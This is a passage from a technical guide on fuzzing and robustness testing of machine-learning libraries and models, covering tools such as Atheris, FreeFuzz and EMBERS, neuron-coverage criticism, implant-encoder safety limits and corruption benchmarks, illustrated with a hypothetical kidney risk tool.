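A bug in a parser can also damage data that came from someone else. *Summoning Demons* (Stevens, Suciu and colleagues, about 2016) reports seven exploitable bugs in machine-learning software: three in the image library OpenCV, two in Malheur (which groups malicious programs by their behaviour), one in the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one in libarchive, which Malheur uses to unpack files. A single corrupted archive could overwrite Malheur's table of features for all its samples, so an attacker could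 change how Malheur grouped files that other people had submitted. The demonstration ran with a standard memory protection switched off, so a real attack would have been harder. The maintainers of Malheur and libarchive have since fixed the bugs.

The lesson holds for accidents as well as attacks. If the kidney tool processed a whole ward's records in one native program, a damaged message about one patient could change another patient's creatinine value after that value had passed every check. The risk sum does not account for this, because it counts at most one wrong output per faulty record. A team should therefore fix memory errors instead of estimating how often they occur.

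The same study used AFL to search for images in which OpenCV missed a face, an early case of fuzzing for wrong predictions. The team found the scikit-learn bug, a loss of precision with very large numbers, by reading the source code, because they had no fuzzer for Python.

### Atheris for Python

Google released such a fuzzer, Atheris, in 2020. It uses libFuzzer to generate inputs and adds a way to measure coverage in Python. Google's *How the Atheris Python Fuzzer Works* (2020) explains that libFuzzer needs the amount of code to be set in advance, whereas Python can load code at any time. Atheris therefore assigns a counter to each new line when the program reaches it, and presents the counters to libFuzzer as if they belonged to a newly loaded library. It can also report the values the program compares, which helps the fuzzer find inputs that satisfy the conditions in "if" statements. By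 the end of 2020, Google's staff had written more than 50 fuzzers with Atheris or its predecessor.

According to PyPI's *Atheris* page, the current version needs Python 3.11 to 3.14 on Linux or macOS. Fuzzing pure Python code requires little else. To use AddressSanitizer on native code that Python calls, the tester has to build a modified version of Python.

Atheris treats any uncaught Python exception as a failure. If the kidney tool's parser correctly rejects "pending" by raising an exception, Atheris will report a crash unless the fuzz target catches that exception. A target that catches every exception hides real faults, so it should catch only those the specification allows.

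Yegorov and colleagues ran Atheris with AddressSanitizer on three libraries. They fuzzed the function that loads saved models in PyTorch 1.13 and found two faults, both in flatbuffers, an outside library for decoding data. They also found an out-of-bounds memory read in the HDF5 code beneath h5py 3.8.0, which the Keras library uses to save and load models, but found no faults in TensorFlow 2.11. All three faults were in native code, and fuzzing that code directly also found them. The study therefore shows that a Python fuzzer can reach native faults, but not that it finds more of them than a native fuzzer.

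### FreeFuzz and its successors

The functions of a machine-learning library take structured arguments instead of files, mostly tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. Python does not declare the types of a function's arguments, so a fuzzer cannot tell from the definition what to supply. *Free Lunch for Testing* (Wei, Deng and colleagues, 2022) solved this with FreeFuzz, which runs code from the libraries' documentation, their developers' tests and 202 public models, and records the arguments each function receives. FreeFuzz then mutates the recorded types and values, and it may also use a value recorded for a similar function.

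FreeFuzz runs the same call on different hardware or with different underlying software and compares the answers, so it can detect wrong results as well as crashes. It covered 1,158 of 2,530 functions and found 49 bugs, 28 in PyTorch 1.8 and 21 in TensorFlow 2.4. The developers confirmed 38 as previously unknown and had fixed 21 by the time the paper appeared. Generating and running 1,000 mutations per function took 7.3 hours for PyTorch and 9.9 hours for TensorFlow.

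One of the PyTorch bugs is a clear example of a silent failure. The function MaxUnpool2d, which enlarges an image-like array, needs a list of positions from another function. When FreeFuzz gave it random positions instead, the program crashed on a CPU but returned a wrong result on a GPU with no error message. A team that had tested this input only on CPUs would have expected a crash, but would have got a wrong result when running the software on a GPU.

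Later tools differ mainly in where they get their inputs and what they compare. TransFuzz, from *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, uses a language model to test other functions for bugs similar to known ones. XAMT, from *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing* (2026), compares equivalent functions in different libraries, so it can catch an error that one library makes on every type of hardware. VistaFuzz, from *Harnessing LLMs for Document-Guided Fuzzing of Python Libraries* (2026), derives its tests from documentation, so it also works on libraries that the older tools do not support.

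| Tool | What it needs | Libraries | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeFuzz | Example code, developers' tests, public models | PyTorch, TensorFlow | 49 bugs, 38 confirmed |
| GPU-Fuzz | Hand-written rules, a GPU | PyTorch, TensorFlow, PaddlePaddle | 13 bugs, 5 of them silent memory errors |
| TransFuzz | Known bugs, a language model | Includes PyTorch | 25 crashes in PyTorch 2.6 (best earlier tool: 7), plus silent bugs |
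| XAMT | Equivalent functions in several libraries | Seven, including PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX | 72 reports, 25 confirmed |
| VistaFuzz | Documentation, a language model | Twelve, including NumPy and OpenCV | 74 reports, 47 confirmed |

The counts are not a ranking of the tools, because the versions, running times and definitions of a bug differ. Even a direct comparison can depend on the version. On PyTorch 2.2, an older tool called Pathfinder found 24 crashes and TransFuzz found 22.

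### Learning which inputs are valid

Many library functions accept only a narrow range of inputs. PyTorch's bmm, for example, multiplies two stacks of matrices. Both arguments must have three dimensions, the stacks must contain the same number of matrices, and the matrices must have compatible sizes. Random arguments almost never satisfy all these conditions, so the fuzzer mostly tests the function's input checks. Two studies from 2026 try to learn the conditions automatically.

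*Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (Naziri, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called Centaur. A language model reads a function's documentation and error messages and proposes formal rules for valid inputs. Centaur keeps the rules that hold for a set of known valid inputs, and a constraint solver uses them to generate new inputs. On 30 functions, about 94% of the learned rules were correct, and they covered about 94% of the rules the researchers had written by hand. About 98% of the inputs Centaur generated for PyTorch were valid, compared with at most 64% for three earlier tools.

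The gain in faults found is less certain. Centaur reached slightly more code than two of the three earlier tools, but the difference was not statistically significant. It led to 26 bug reports, of which developers confirmed 18 and rejected 4. Comparing results across hardware is an imperfect test oracle. In one rejected report, a CPU and a GPU gave results that differed by about a billion, which the developers considered normal for the numerical libraries involved.

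Molina, Naziri and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Deep Learning Library Testing with Machine Learning*, use a simpler method. They ran each of 183 functions on 10,000 generated inputs, recorded which inputs raised an error, and trained classifiers to predict errors using only the shapes of the tensor arguments. The classifiers were over 91% accurate on new inputs, but about 83% of the training inputs were invalid, so a classifier that rejected everything would have been right about that often. For bmm, the classifier identified almost no valid inputs, because random generation had produced only about four valid examples to learn from.

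The classifiers raised the share of valid inputs from 29.1% to 60.7% on 41 functions when used to filter the output of an existing fuzzer, ACETest. However, they also discarded good inputs, and the number of valid inputs per second fell from 58.3 to 42. That rate rose only for functions where ACETest had rarely produced valid inputs, from 13.4 to 17.9 per second. Molina and colleagues also tested the filter on 22 inputs known to trigger bugs, and it discarded 6. They call the effect on bug finding negligible, but 6 of 22 is a substantial loss. The loss was smaller where the training data contained more valid examples.

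A filter that removes invalid inputs also removes those that reveal a missing check, such as the random positions that FreeFuzz gave to MaxUnpool2d. Learned rules are useful for finding errors in a function's calculations, but a campaign to test malformed inputs should also include inputs that deliberately break those rules.

### What a clean campaign shows

A clean campaign, meaning one that ends without a failure, shows that one version of the program, built in one way, did not crash, hang or set off a sanitizer on the inputs the fuzzer generated. It does not test code that the fuzzer never reached, and even the code that ran may be wrong for other values. For example, VistaFuzz found that a mathematical function in PyTorch and TensorFlow returns infinity at 713, although the true value is small enough to store. A test at 1 could run the same lines of code and find nothing. Wrong scores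 also go unnoticed unless the fuzz target checks them.

Yegorov and colleagues' clean result for TensorFlow illustrates this. They fuzzed selected functions in five modules, including those for images and audio, and stopped after an hour without new coverage or after 24 hours in total. Naziri and colleagues later used different inputs, compared results between processors, and reported 13 bugs in TensorFlow, 10 of which the developers confirmed. The two results are compatible because the campaigns tested different functions and versions for different faults.

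A clean result therefore means little without a record of the campaign. The table shows a suitable record for the kidney tool's parser, with invented figures.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Parser 2.3.1, with the version of every library it uses |
| Build and machine | AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer on; compiler, operating system and processor |
| Fuzz target | The function that decodes one record; it catches only the "invalid record" exception |
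| Seeds | 240 valid and 60 faulty records, kept on file; random seed 7 |
| Limits per input | 2 seconds, 512 MB of memory, 10,000 bytes |
| Duration | 24 hours, 310 million inputs, no new coverage in the last 9 hours |
| Coverage | 91% of the parser's branches, with a reason for each branch not reached |
| Failures | 212 failing inputs, 3 unique faults |
| Fixes | All 3 repaired in version 2.3.2; the failing inputs no longer fail; a new 24-hour campaign was clean |

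The record should include the versions of outside libraries, because many of the faults were in three of them, flatbuffers, HDF5 and libarchive. It should also identify the machine used, because Wei and colleagues found that some tests failed on one computer and passed on another with the same script and library version.

LibFuzzer's default limits can hide a performance failure. It counts an input as a hang only after 1,200 seconds, so a record that froze the kidney tool for 19 minutes would pass. If the tester supplies no seeds and sets no maximum length, libFuzzer generates nothing longer than 4,096 bytes. It also normally stops at the first failure, so a short campaign that found one fault may have left most of the program unexplored.

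The number of unique faults is more informative than the number of failing inputs, which depends mostly on how long the fuzzer kept hitting the same fault. The failing inputs are still worth keeping because libFuzzer can rerun saved files without generating new ones, so the team can check within minutes whether a later version has brought back an old fault.

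## Can fuzzing find wrong answers from the model itself?

Fuzzing can find wrong answers from a model, but only if the tester has a way to recognise them. A model returns an output for almost any array of numbers of the right size, so a fuzzer that checks only for crashes will miss an error such as a 5% risk score for a patient whose kidneys are failing.

### The oracle problem and its substitutes

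A fuzzer can produce a million patient records overnight, but nobody knows the true risk of each imaginary patient. Testers call this the oracle problem. Real data is slow to label as well. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of malware detection, where even a security professional has trouble judging a program without running it. Testers therefore use weaker oracles that do not require the right answer.

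The first is a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should respond to a change in the input. If a scan shows a tumour, the same scan rotated by two degrees still shows it, so a model that changes its diagnosis must be wrong about one of the two images. For the kidney tool, writing creatinine as 1.40 instead of 1.4 should not change the score, and raising creatinine alone should not lower it. *DeepTest* (2017) applied such relations to models that steer cars, using transformed road images.

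An expert needs to agree the limits of each relation. For example, mirroring a chest X-ray moves the heart to the other side of the body, which would be a finding in a real patient. A metamorphic test also can't detect a mistake that the model makes on both images.

In differential testing, testers give one input to several models built for the same task and investigate any disagreement. Pei and colleagues used it to find a driving model that correctly turned left on one road image but turned right into the guardrail on a slightly darker version. The method needs at least two models that make different mistakes. If three kidney models all learned from records in mg/dL, they would probably agree that a creatinine of 0.35 is healthy.

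The last substitute is a hard limit on the output. For example, a risk of 130% is wrong whatever the input was. Such checks rarely raise false alarms, but they catch few errors, because an incorrect risk of 5% is still within the limit.

### Neuron coverage

A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new code. This does not work for most neural networks, because nearly every input runs the same code. Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs ran 100% of the lines in each of their 15 models. They proposed counting neurons instead, the small computing units that make up a network. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one input x in the test set T:

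neuron coverage = (number of neurons with output > t for at least one x in T) / (total number of neurons)

Suppose a tiny version of the kidney model has two inputs, rescaled creatinine (c) and rescaled urine output (u), and four neurons. The table shows each neuron's output for three invented patients.

| Neuron | Patient A: c = 0.8, u = 0.5 | Patient B: c = −0.4, u = 0.2 | Patient C: c = 5.9, u = −1 |
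|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, c) | 0.8 | 0 | 5.9 |
| max(0, −c) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| max(0, u) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| max(0, c − u − 3) | 0 | 0 | 3.9 |

With a threshold of 0, patient A covers two of the four neurons, or 50%. Adding patient B raises coverage to 75%, and adding patient C raises it to 100%.

Suppose patient C's creatinine arrives in mmol/L, so c becomes −1.3. Only the second neuron is active, and patient B has already covered it, so the fuzzer would not add this record to its corpus, even though the record causes a dangerous silent failure. With a threshold of 0.75, the three patients cover only 50%, and the faulty record would raise coverage to 75%, so the fuzzer would keep it. Whether the fuzzer keeps the record depends on a threshold that has no clinical meaning.

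### Early tools

DeepXplore combined neuron coverage with differential testing. It starts from an input that several models classify alike, picks one model at random and changes the input in small steps to increase this sum:

(the other models' probabilities for the original class) − λ₁ × (the chosen model's probability for that class) + λ₂ × (the output of one inactive neuron)

The first two terms push the models towards disagreement, the third increases coverage, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. Because a neural network is differentiable, the tool can calculate which change to the input raises the sum fastest. Further rules keep the inputs realistic. For images, one rule allows only a uniform change in brightness. For Android malware, the tool may add entries to an app's manifest (the file that lists its permissions and components) but not delete any, so that the app still works.

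Pei and colleagues started from 2,000 inputs per model and found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each. The coverage term contributed little to this number. In one run on handwritten digits, switching it on raised coverage from 69.4% to 70.6% and reduced the disagreements from 871 to 776. Pei and colleagues argued that the inputs became more diverse, but they measured diversity as the average distance between each changed image and its original, so a higher value could equally mean that the images were more distorted.

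DeepGauge (2018) introduced finer coverage criteria. One divides each neuron's output range into sections and counts how many the tests reach, and another counts outputs outside the range seen in training. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, note that in DeepGauge's evaluation, adding adversarial examples to existing test sets raised coverage on most of the criteria. This does not show that increasing coverage is a good way to find errors.

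TensorFuzz (2018) applied the mutation loop of ordinary fuzzers to neural networks. It kept an input if the resulting pattern of neuron outputs was far from all earlier ones, and it found inputs that produced NaN and inputs on which a model disagreed with a compressed copy of itself. DeepHunter (2019) used a similar loop with image changes such as rotation, blurring and noise. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that DeepHunter uncovered fewer defects than methods that, like DeepXplore, follow the model's gradient.

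### The case against neuron coverage

An early objection was that neuron coverage is too easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered close to 100% of the neurons. In Pei and colleagues' own results, the full test set for their malicious-PDF detectors covered every neuron, yet the detectors still misclassified almost 4% of the files. Coverage had already reached its maximum, so it could not have guided a search for further errors.

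*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the early tools probably found faults because they searched for adversarial inputs, and that high coverage contributed little.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this more directly. They extended two standard attack algorithms with a term that pushed inactive neurons to fire, and generated 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images for eight models. They then checked whether suites with higher coverage had more successful attacks, more natural images and a more even spread of predicted classes.

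| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of predictions | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The study counted only adversarial examples as defects, so it does not show how coverage relates to ordinary mistakes. Harel-Canada and colleagues also stress that they measured correlation and do not consider coverage useless. They warn against using coverage as the goal of test generation. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several of DeepGauge's coverage criteria with the number of faults that subsets of test data revealed, and rarely found a significant positive correlation.

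### Better coverage measures

Researchers responded with surprise adequacy, which measures how far an input's pattern of neuron outputs lies from the patterns the training data produced. Testers turn this distance into a coverage measure by dividing its range into intervals and counting how many the test set reaches. This measure is closer to what a tester wants to know, but *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* cites studies in which surprise metrics, just like neuron coverage, did not correlate with fault detection.

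*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposed NLC, a distribution-aware criterion that measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together, without any threshold. The paper reported a strong positive correlation between NLC and a test set's ability to reveal faults.

In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) dispute that NLC is a coverage measure. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs. Two tests with outputs of 10 and −10 give a variance of 100, but adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though extra tests cannot undo what earlier ones covered. NLC's designers avoided this by ignoring any test that lowers the value, but that makes the result depend on the order of the tests. The final value is 62.5 if the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 run first, and 100 if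 they run last. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, shuffling a real test set changed the result by up to 10.42%. The last layer also contributed over 89% of the total in every case, so the other layers had little effect.

Kim and colleagues also question the evidence for NLC. Its designers assumed that small adversarial changes weaken a test set if they do not alter the model's predictions. In a test on 101 deliberately damaged copies of a model, the original images exposed 44 copies and the changed images exposed 46. The difference is small, but it shows that the assumption does not always hold.

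NLC also has no maximum, so a team cannot use it to decide when to stop testing. Neuron coverage has a maximum, but reaching it gives little evidence about the remaining errors. Neither measure is therefore a suitable acceptance criterion. A team can still use one to choose inputs for mutation if, in a trial on its own model, this finds more distinct errors than random mutation in the same time.

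### Test prioritisation

Another response is to have experts label some of the inputs, starting with the likely errors. DeepGini, an early method, uses only the model's output probabilities and ranks each input by 1 minus the sum of their squares. If the kidney tool gives a 50% risk, the score is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5, the highest possible for two classes. If it gives a 2% risk, the score is about 0.04. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025) notes that DeepGini finds wrong predictions more efficiently than random or coverage-based selection. However, DeepGini ranks confident mistakes last, and these include the most dangerous silent failures.

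*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) addresses this weakness with a method called DuFP. For each test input, DuFP looks at nearby training examples, meaning those that the model's second-to-last layer represents similarly. An input scores high if it lies between its predicted class and another class, or far from the training examples of its predicted class. The kidney record with the wrong unit might score high for the second reason, because low creatinine with low urine output is an unusual combination. In 18 comparisons with 23 other methods on clean, corrupted and adversarial data, DuFP ranked the errors best in 14 and second-best in 4.

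DuFP needs the model's internals and its training data, which a hospital that buys a tool may not have. Rahman and Eisty's method needs only the model's answers. It trains a substitute model to imitate the original, makes slightly altered copies of the substitute and ranks adversarial inputs by how often the copies change their answer. In their experiments, it found faults faster than the methods they compared it with.

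Prioritisation reduces the labelling work but does not eliminate it. It also selects inputs that are likely to fail, so if the kidney tool gets 40 of the 100 top-ranked records wrong, that 40% is not its overall error rate and cannot be used in the risk sum.

### Fuzzing models that control neural implants

Hard limits work best where safety depends on measurable properties of the output. In *Fuzzing the brain*, Downing, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested encoders, the models that convert camera images into electrical pulses for each electrode in a visual prosthesis. These implants stimulate the retina or the brain's visual cortex to give blind people some sight. Too much charge can damage tissue, so testers can use limits from device specifications and published research as the oracle, without having to decide what the right pulse pattern for an image would be.

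| Violation | Condition | Limit, retina | Limit, cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible pulse | 2 × duration (ms) > 1000 / frequency (Hz) | Set by the frequency | Cannot occur, because duration and frequency are fixed |
| Too much charge | Duration × current on one electrode > limit | 0.628 µC | 20.4 nC |
| Too much current | Sum of the currents on all electrodes > limit | 6 mA | 3.6 mA |
| Too many active electrodes | Number of electrodes with current > limit | 100 of 225 | 30 of 60 |

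For example, a 2-millisecond pulse at 400 microamperes delivers 0.8 µC, which is above the retinal limit. At 100 Hz each cycle lasts 10 milliseconds, so a pulse with two 6-millisecond phases cannot fit in one.

The fuzzer rotated, blurred, brightened and otherwise altered images, and recorded every output that broke a limit. Downing and colleagues compared four simple strategies, five neuron-coverage metrics and six new metrics, running each for the same time. One of the two best new metrics divides each output value by its limit, so 0.8 µC on a retinal electrode becomes 0.8 / 0.628 = 1.27. The ratios are sorted into intervals, and the fuzzer keeps an image if it reaches a new interval for any limit or electrode. The other metric sorts the raw output values instead of the ratios. Both gave a better combination of number and diversity of violations than the neuron-coverage metrics.

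The comparison depends on how much weight diversity is given. A simple strategy that made many near-copies of the worst image found many violations but scored very low on diversity, and Downing and colleagues left it out of their plots as an outlier. That was reasonable, because the copies may all expose the same fault.

The team then used the first metric to compare six retinal and three cortical encoders. One retinal encoder, trained without safety terms, broke the pulse and charge limits more than 500,000 times. Some repairs increased other violations. For example, penalising long pulses and high frequencies during training reduced impossible pulses but increased charge violations. The standard cortical encoder activated too many electrodes more often than two modified encoders did, but it had a better validation loss, the usual measure of how well a model does its task, so a developer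 who chose by validation loss alone would have picked it.

All the tests were simulations. Clinical devices also have hardware or firmware safeguards that reduce or block unsafe pulses, so a violation by the encoder would not necessarily hurt a patient. However, the device would depend on these final safeguards, and the patient might receive a different pattern from the one the encoder produced. The limits also do not test whether the encoder works correctly, because a safe pulse pattern can still represent the wrong image.

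### Fuzzing deep-research systems

Deep-research systems are language-model agents that split a question into smaller ones, search the web and combine the results into an answer. They have no numerical safety limits, so *EMBERS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a metamorphic relation: rewording a question without changing its meaning should not change the answer.

They first examined 384 wrong answers from 1,932 recorded runs of three systems, looking for the first error in each that the system never corrected. This error occurred when the system interpreted the question or split it up in 65.6% of cases, during the search in 24.2% and during the final reasoning in 10.2%. They grouped the errors into nine types and used these to write nine mutation rules. For example, one rule replaces a name with an indirect description, and another rewrites a search query in colloquial language.

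EMBERS, the resulting fuzzer, starts only from questions that the system under test has answered correctly three times in a row. A language model applies a mutation rule to a question and searches the web to check that the new wording is still accurate. The system then answers the mutated question, and a language model compares the new answer with the reference answer. EMBERS records a wrong answer as a failure. If the answer is right but the run was unusually long, EMBERS keeps the question for further mutation.

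Li, Wang and colleagues ran EMBERS for 24 hours on each of the 16 combinations of two research frameworks, two language models and four sets of questions. EMBERS recorded 8,340 failures, 3.21 times as many as DR-Arena, which generates new research tasks, and 7.87 times as many as RobustAlpacaEval, which paraphrases questions. The most productive rule, which makes the context of a question less explicit, caused a failure in 65.95% of its tests, compared with 20.84% for adding irrelevant words to a search query.

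Some of the 8,340 failures are not genuine. Two people checked a sample of 384 EMBERS tests and judged that 93.49% kept the original intent and 88.80% kept all the information needed for the answer. They agreed with 88.02% of the automated verdicts. The most common defect was the loss of a detail that identified the right answer. One mutation made the year and score in a question about the Eurovision Song Contest so vague that nobody could tell which countries it meant. The rule that caused this was also the most productive, so its failure rate probably includes many unfair questions.

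Chance also causes false failures, because these systems can give different answers to the same question. A system that answers a question correctly 80% of the time has a 51% chance of passing all three initial runs, and it would then fail the next run 20% of the time even with the same wording. EMBERS ran each mutated question only once. Rerunning the original question as often as its mutations would show how many of the failures the rewording caused.

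The comparison with DR-Arena still favours EMBERS, because only 28.13% of DR-Arena's questions kept the original intent. RobustAlpacaEval's questions kept it 99.22% of the time, more often than those of EMBERS, but this difference is far too small to explain a 7.87-fold gap. The recorded runs were also useful for repairs. After the team trained one of the language models on them, the share of questions it answered correctly on all three attempts rose from 48.54% to 54.49% on one benchmark and from 60.43% to 69.57% on another.

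### When does a failure matter?

A fuzzer can find failures on inputs that no user will send. A record with an age of 18, a creatinine of 20, a potassium of 1.5 and a urine output of 10 passes every range check in the kidney tool, but such a patient is practically impossible, so a strange score for that record is a low priority. Suppose the score falls from 40% to 12% when potassium changes from 4.6 to 4.7. Laboratory measurements can easily differ by that much, so this failure could affect ordinary patients and the developers should investigate it.

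Before counting a failure, the team should confirm that the oracle is right. An expert checks that the change in a metamorphic test should not have changed the answer, or decides which model is wrong in a differential test. The team should also reduce the mutation to the part that causes the failure, as it would with a parser's failing input. If the model fails on an image after rotation, blurring and added noise, but a one-degree rotation alone is enough to cause the failure, the failure is much more likely to occur in use than if it required all three changes.

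The team can then add the failure to the risk sum as a new fault class. The injection tests for that class need fresh records. The fuzzer kept its examples because they failed, so reusing them would exaggerate the error rate.

Rarity is a poor reason to dismiss a failure that someone could cause on purpose, since an attacker can send the same input repeatedly. It is also a poor reason when a single output could cause serious harm and a simple check could block it. For example, a few lines of code can stop an encoder from exceeding a charge limit, so developers should add them before they know how often the triggering image occurs.

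Failures on ordinary inputs deserve at least as much attention as failures on unusual ones. Kim and colleagues point out that coverage research has concentrated on adversarial examples, although models also make mistakes on normal and borderline data. A hospital also needs to know how common kinds of data corruption affect a model's accuracy, which requires testing it on a fixed set of corrupted inputs with known answers.

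## How much does performance fall on damaged inputs?

Damaged inputs can reduce a model's useful accuracy by almost nothing or by most of it, depending on the kind of damage, the model and the software that prepares the input. Researchers measure the loss with corruption benchmarks. They take a clean test set with known answers, apply specific kinds of damage to copies of it at graded severities, and calculate the error rate on each copy. This largely avoids the oracle problem, because a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after someone adds noise.

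### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the template for many later benchmarks. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital damage such as JPEG compression. Each corruption has five severities, so every image has 75 damaged versions. Because the benchmark measures how well a model copes with unfamiliar damage, developers should not train the model on these corruptions before testing it.

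Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, hides an object more often than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early image classifier. If E(s, c) is the error rate for corruption c at severity s, then:

corruption error for c = (sum of the model's E(s, c) over the five severities) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

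The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100%, and lower is better. The table shows the calculation for two corruptions, with invented error rates.

| Corruption | Model's errors at severities 1 to 5 (%) | AlexNet's errors (%) | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 35, 45, 60, 75, 85 (sum 300) | 62, 72, 80, 90, 96 (sum 400) | 300 / 400 = 75% |
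| Brightness | 22, 25, 28, 34, 41 (sum 150) | 45, 50, 58, 68, 79 (sum 300) | 150 / 300 = 50% |

The mCE for these two corruptions is (75 + 50) / 2 = 62.5%.

A model can achieve a low mCE just by making few errors on clean images. The relative mCE corrects for this by subtracting the clean error from the error at each severity. Suppose that, summed over five severities of noise, a model's errors total 300 points and AlexNet's total 400, while their clean errors are 20% and 40%. Noise adds 300 − 5 × 20 = 200 points to the model's errors and 400 − 5 × 40 = 200 points to AlexNet's. The relative corruption error is 100%, so the model loses as much accuracy to noise as AlexNet does. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real models. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a later and deeper network, the clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and the mCE from 100% to 76.7%, but relative robustness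 barely changed and may even have declined.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The best recent models do much better. The 7-billion-parameter image model in *DINOv3* (2025) scores 19.6 on ImageNet-C, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor. The results table marks the score only as "lower is better", so it could be an mCE or a plain error rate. If it is an mCE, it is about a quarter of ResNet-50's. If it is a plain error rate, corruption raises the model's error modestly, from 11.6% to 19.6%.

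Many systems use weaker models, however. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text, correctly classified only 25.7% of the corrupted images in ImageNet-C. Its accuracy was 55.0% on images with altered brightness and 13.0% on those with Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Meta that turn an image into a list of numbers for other software to use. It found that the models were generally not robust to nine common kinds of editing, including JPEG compression and contrast changes, and that classifiers relying on their output became less accurate.

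The choice of severities also affects the score. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object. A wrong answer on such an image is weak evidence about robustness, since a person might not recognise the object either. Testers can still use these images if the expected response is a refusal.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can lose more accuracy from mild damage of one kind than from severe damage of another. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 such models in *VLM-RobustBench*, using 133 combinations of damage type and severity. On a set of 869 multiple-choice questions, severe darkening lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while mild "glass blur", which makes an image look as if it is seen through frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1. Flipping an image vertically did more harm than 39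 of the 42 graded corruptions at their highest severity.

### Medical images

Medical benchmarks need corruptions that suit the imaging equipment. *RobustMedSAM* (2026) uses speckle noise for ultrasound, motion artefacts for MRI and CT scans, and compression artefacts for endoscopy. An artefact is a distortion caused by imaging or storage.

Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture*, tested a model designed to detect fractures of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone. They applied more than 40 treatments to 640 hospital X-rays, 295 with a fracture and 345 without. The counts in the table are calculated from the rates they report.

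| Treatment | Accuracy | Missed fractures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 26 | 25 |
| Different conversion from 12-bit to 8-bit grey levels | 91.9% | 26 | 26 |
| Strongest grey noise | 77.3% | 35 | 110 |
| Strongest blur | 72.0% | 47 | 132 |
| Whole X-ray shrunk to 400 pixels wide | 71.9% | 25 | 155 |
| Strongest contrast enhancement | 77.0% | 136 | 11 |

Noise and contrast enhancement reduced accuracy by almost the same amount, but the model missed 35 fractures with noise and 136 with enhanced contrast. The contrast result is more worrying because nobody would consider the image damaged. Radiology software can enhance contrast to help people read an X-ray, and a model that receives the enhanced image may overlook the fracture. The model's accuracy fell to 86.1% at a JPEG compression strength of 70 and to 76.6% at 90, although Lin and colleagues describe it as surprisingly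 resilient to JPEG compression.

The loss also depends on how developers prepared the training images. *Pulmonary abnormality screening on chest x-rays from different machine specifications*, a 2023 study, compared models trained with different preprocessing. It used the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random abnormal case above a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. Under the same added noise, the AUC was 0.801 with one preprocessing method and 0.500 with another.

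High accuracy on clean images doesn't guarantee high accuracy on corrupted ones. *BioFuse* tested a combination of several medical image models on MedMNIST-C, a medical counterpart of ImageNet-C. The combined model's error on clean images of blood cells was only 1.2%, but its error on corrupted ones was 2.1 times AlexNet's. Its error on corrupted images was higher than AlexNet's on 11 of the 12 datasets, and 64% higher on average.

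*Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts* (Cheng, Ong and colleagues, 2025) tested general and medical vision-language models on brain scans, retinal scans and chest X-rays. For chest X-rays, average accuracy was 60.4% on the original images, and weak artefacts reduced it by about a tenth, to roughly 54%. Half of the patients were healthy, so guessing would score 50%, and the drop removed more than half of the models' advantage over guessing. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the figures do not describe current systems.

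Some artefacts improved the results. Slightly cropping the brain scans raised one Claude model's accuracy at detecting tumours by 13.3%, to 73.9%. Such a gain shows that the model's answers depend on something that should not affect them, so it is not evidence of robustness.

### Tables

Some faults in tables can't be made more or less severe. For example, a creatinine value is either in the right unit or not. Testers can instead vary how many fields contain a fault. They should measure accuracy on the faulty records alone, because rare faults barely change overall accuracy.

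Three common faults affect the kidney tool differently. In this example, its developers have set it to replace a missing creatinine value with the training average of 1.0 mg/dL.

| Fault | Records that pass the range check | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Missing creatinine, filled with 1.0 | All | Too low for patients with failing kidneys |
| Creatinine in mmol/L | Those with a true value above about 2.3 mg/dL | Too low |
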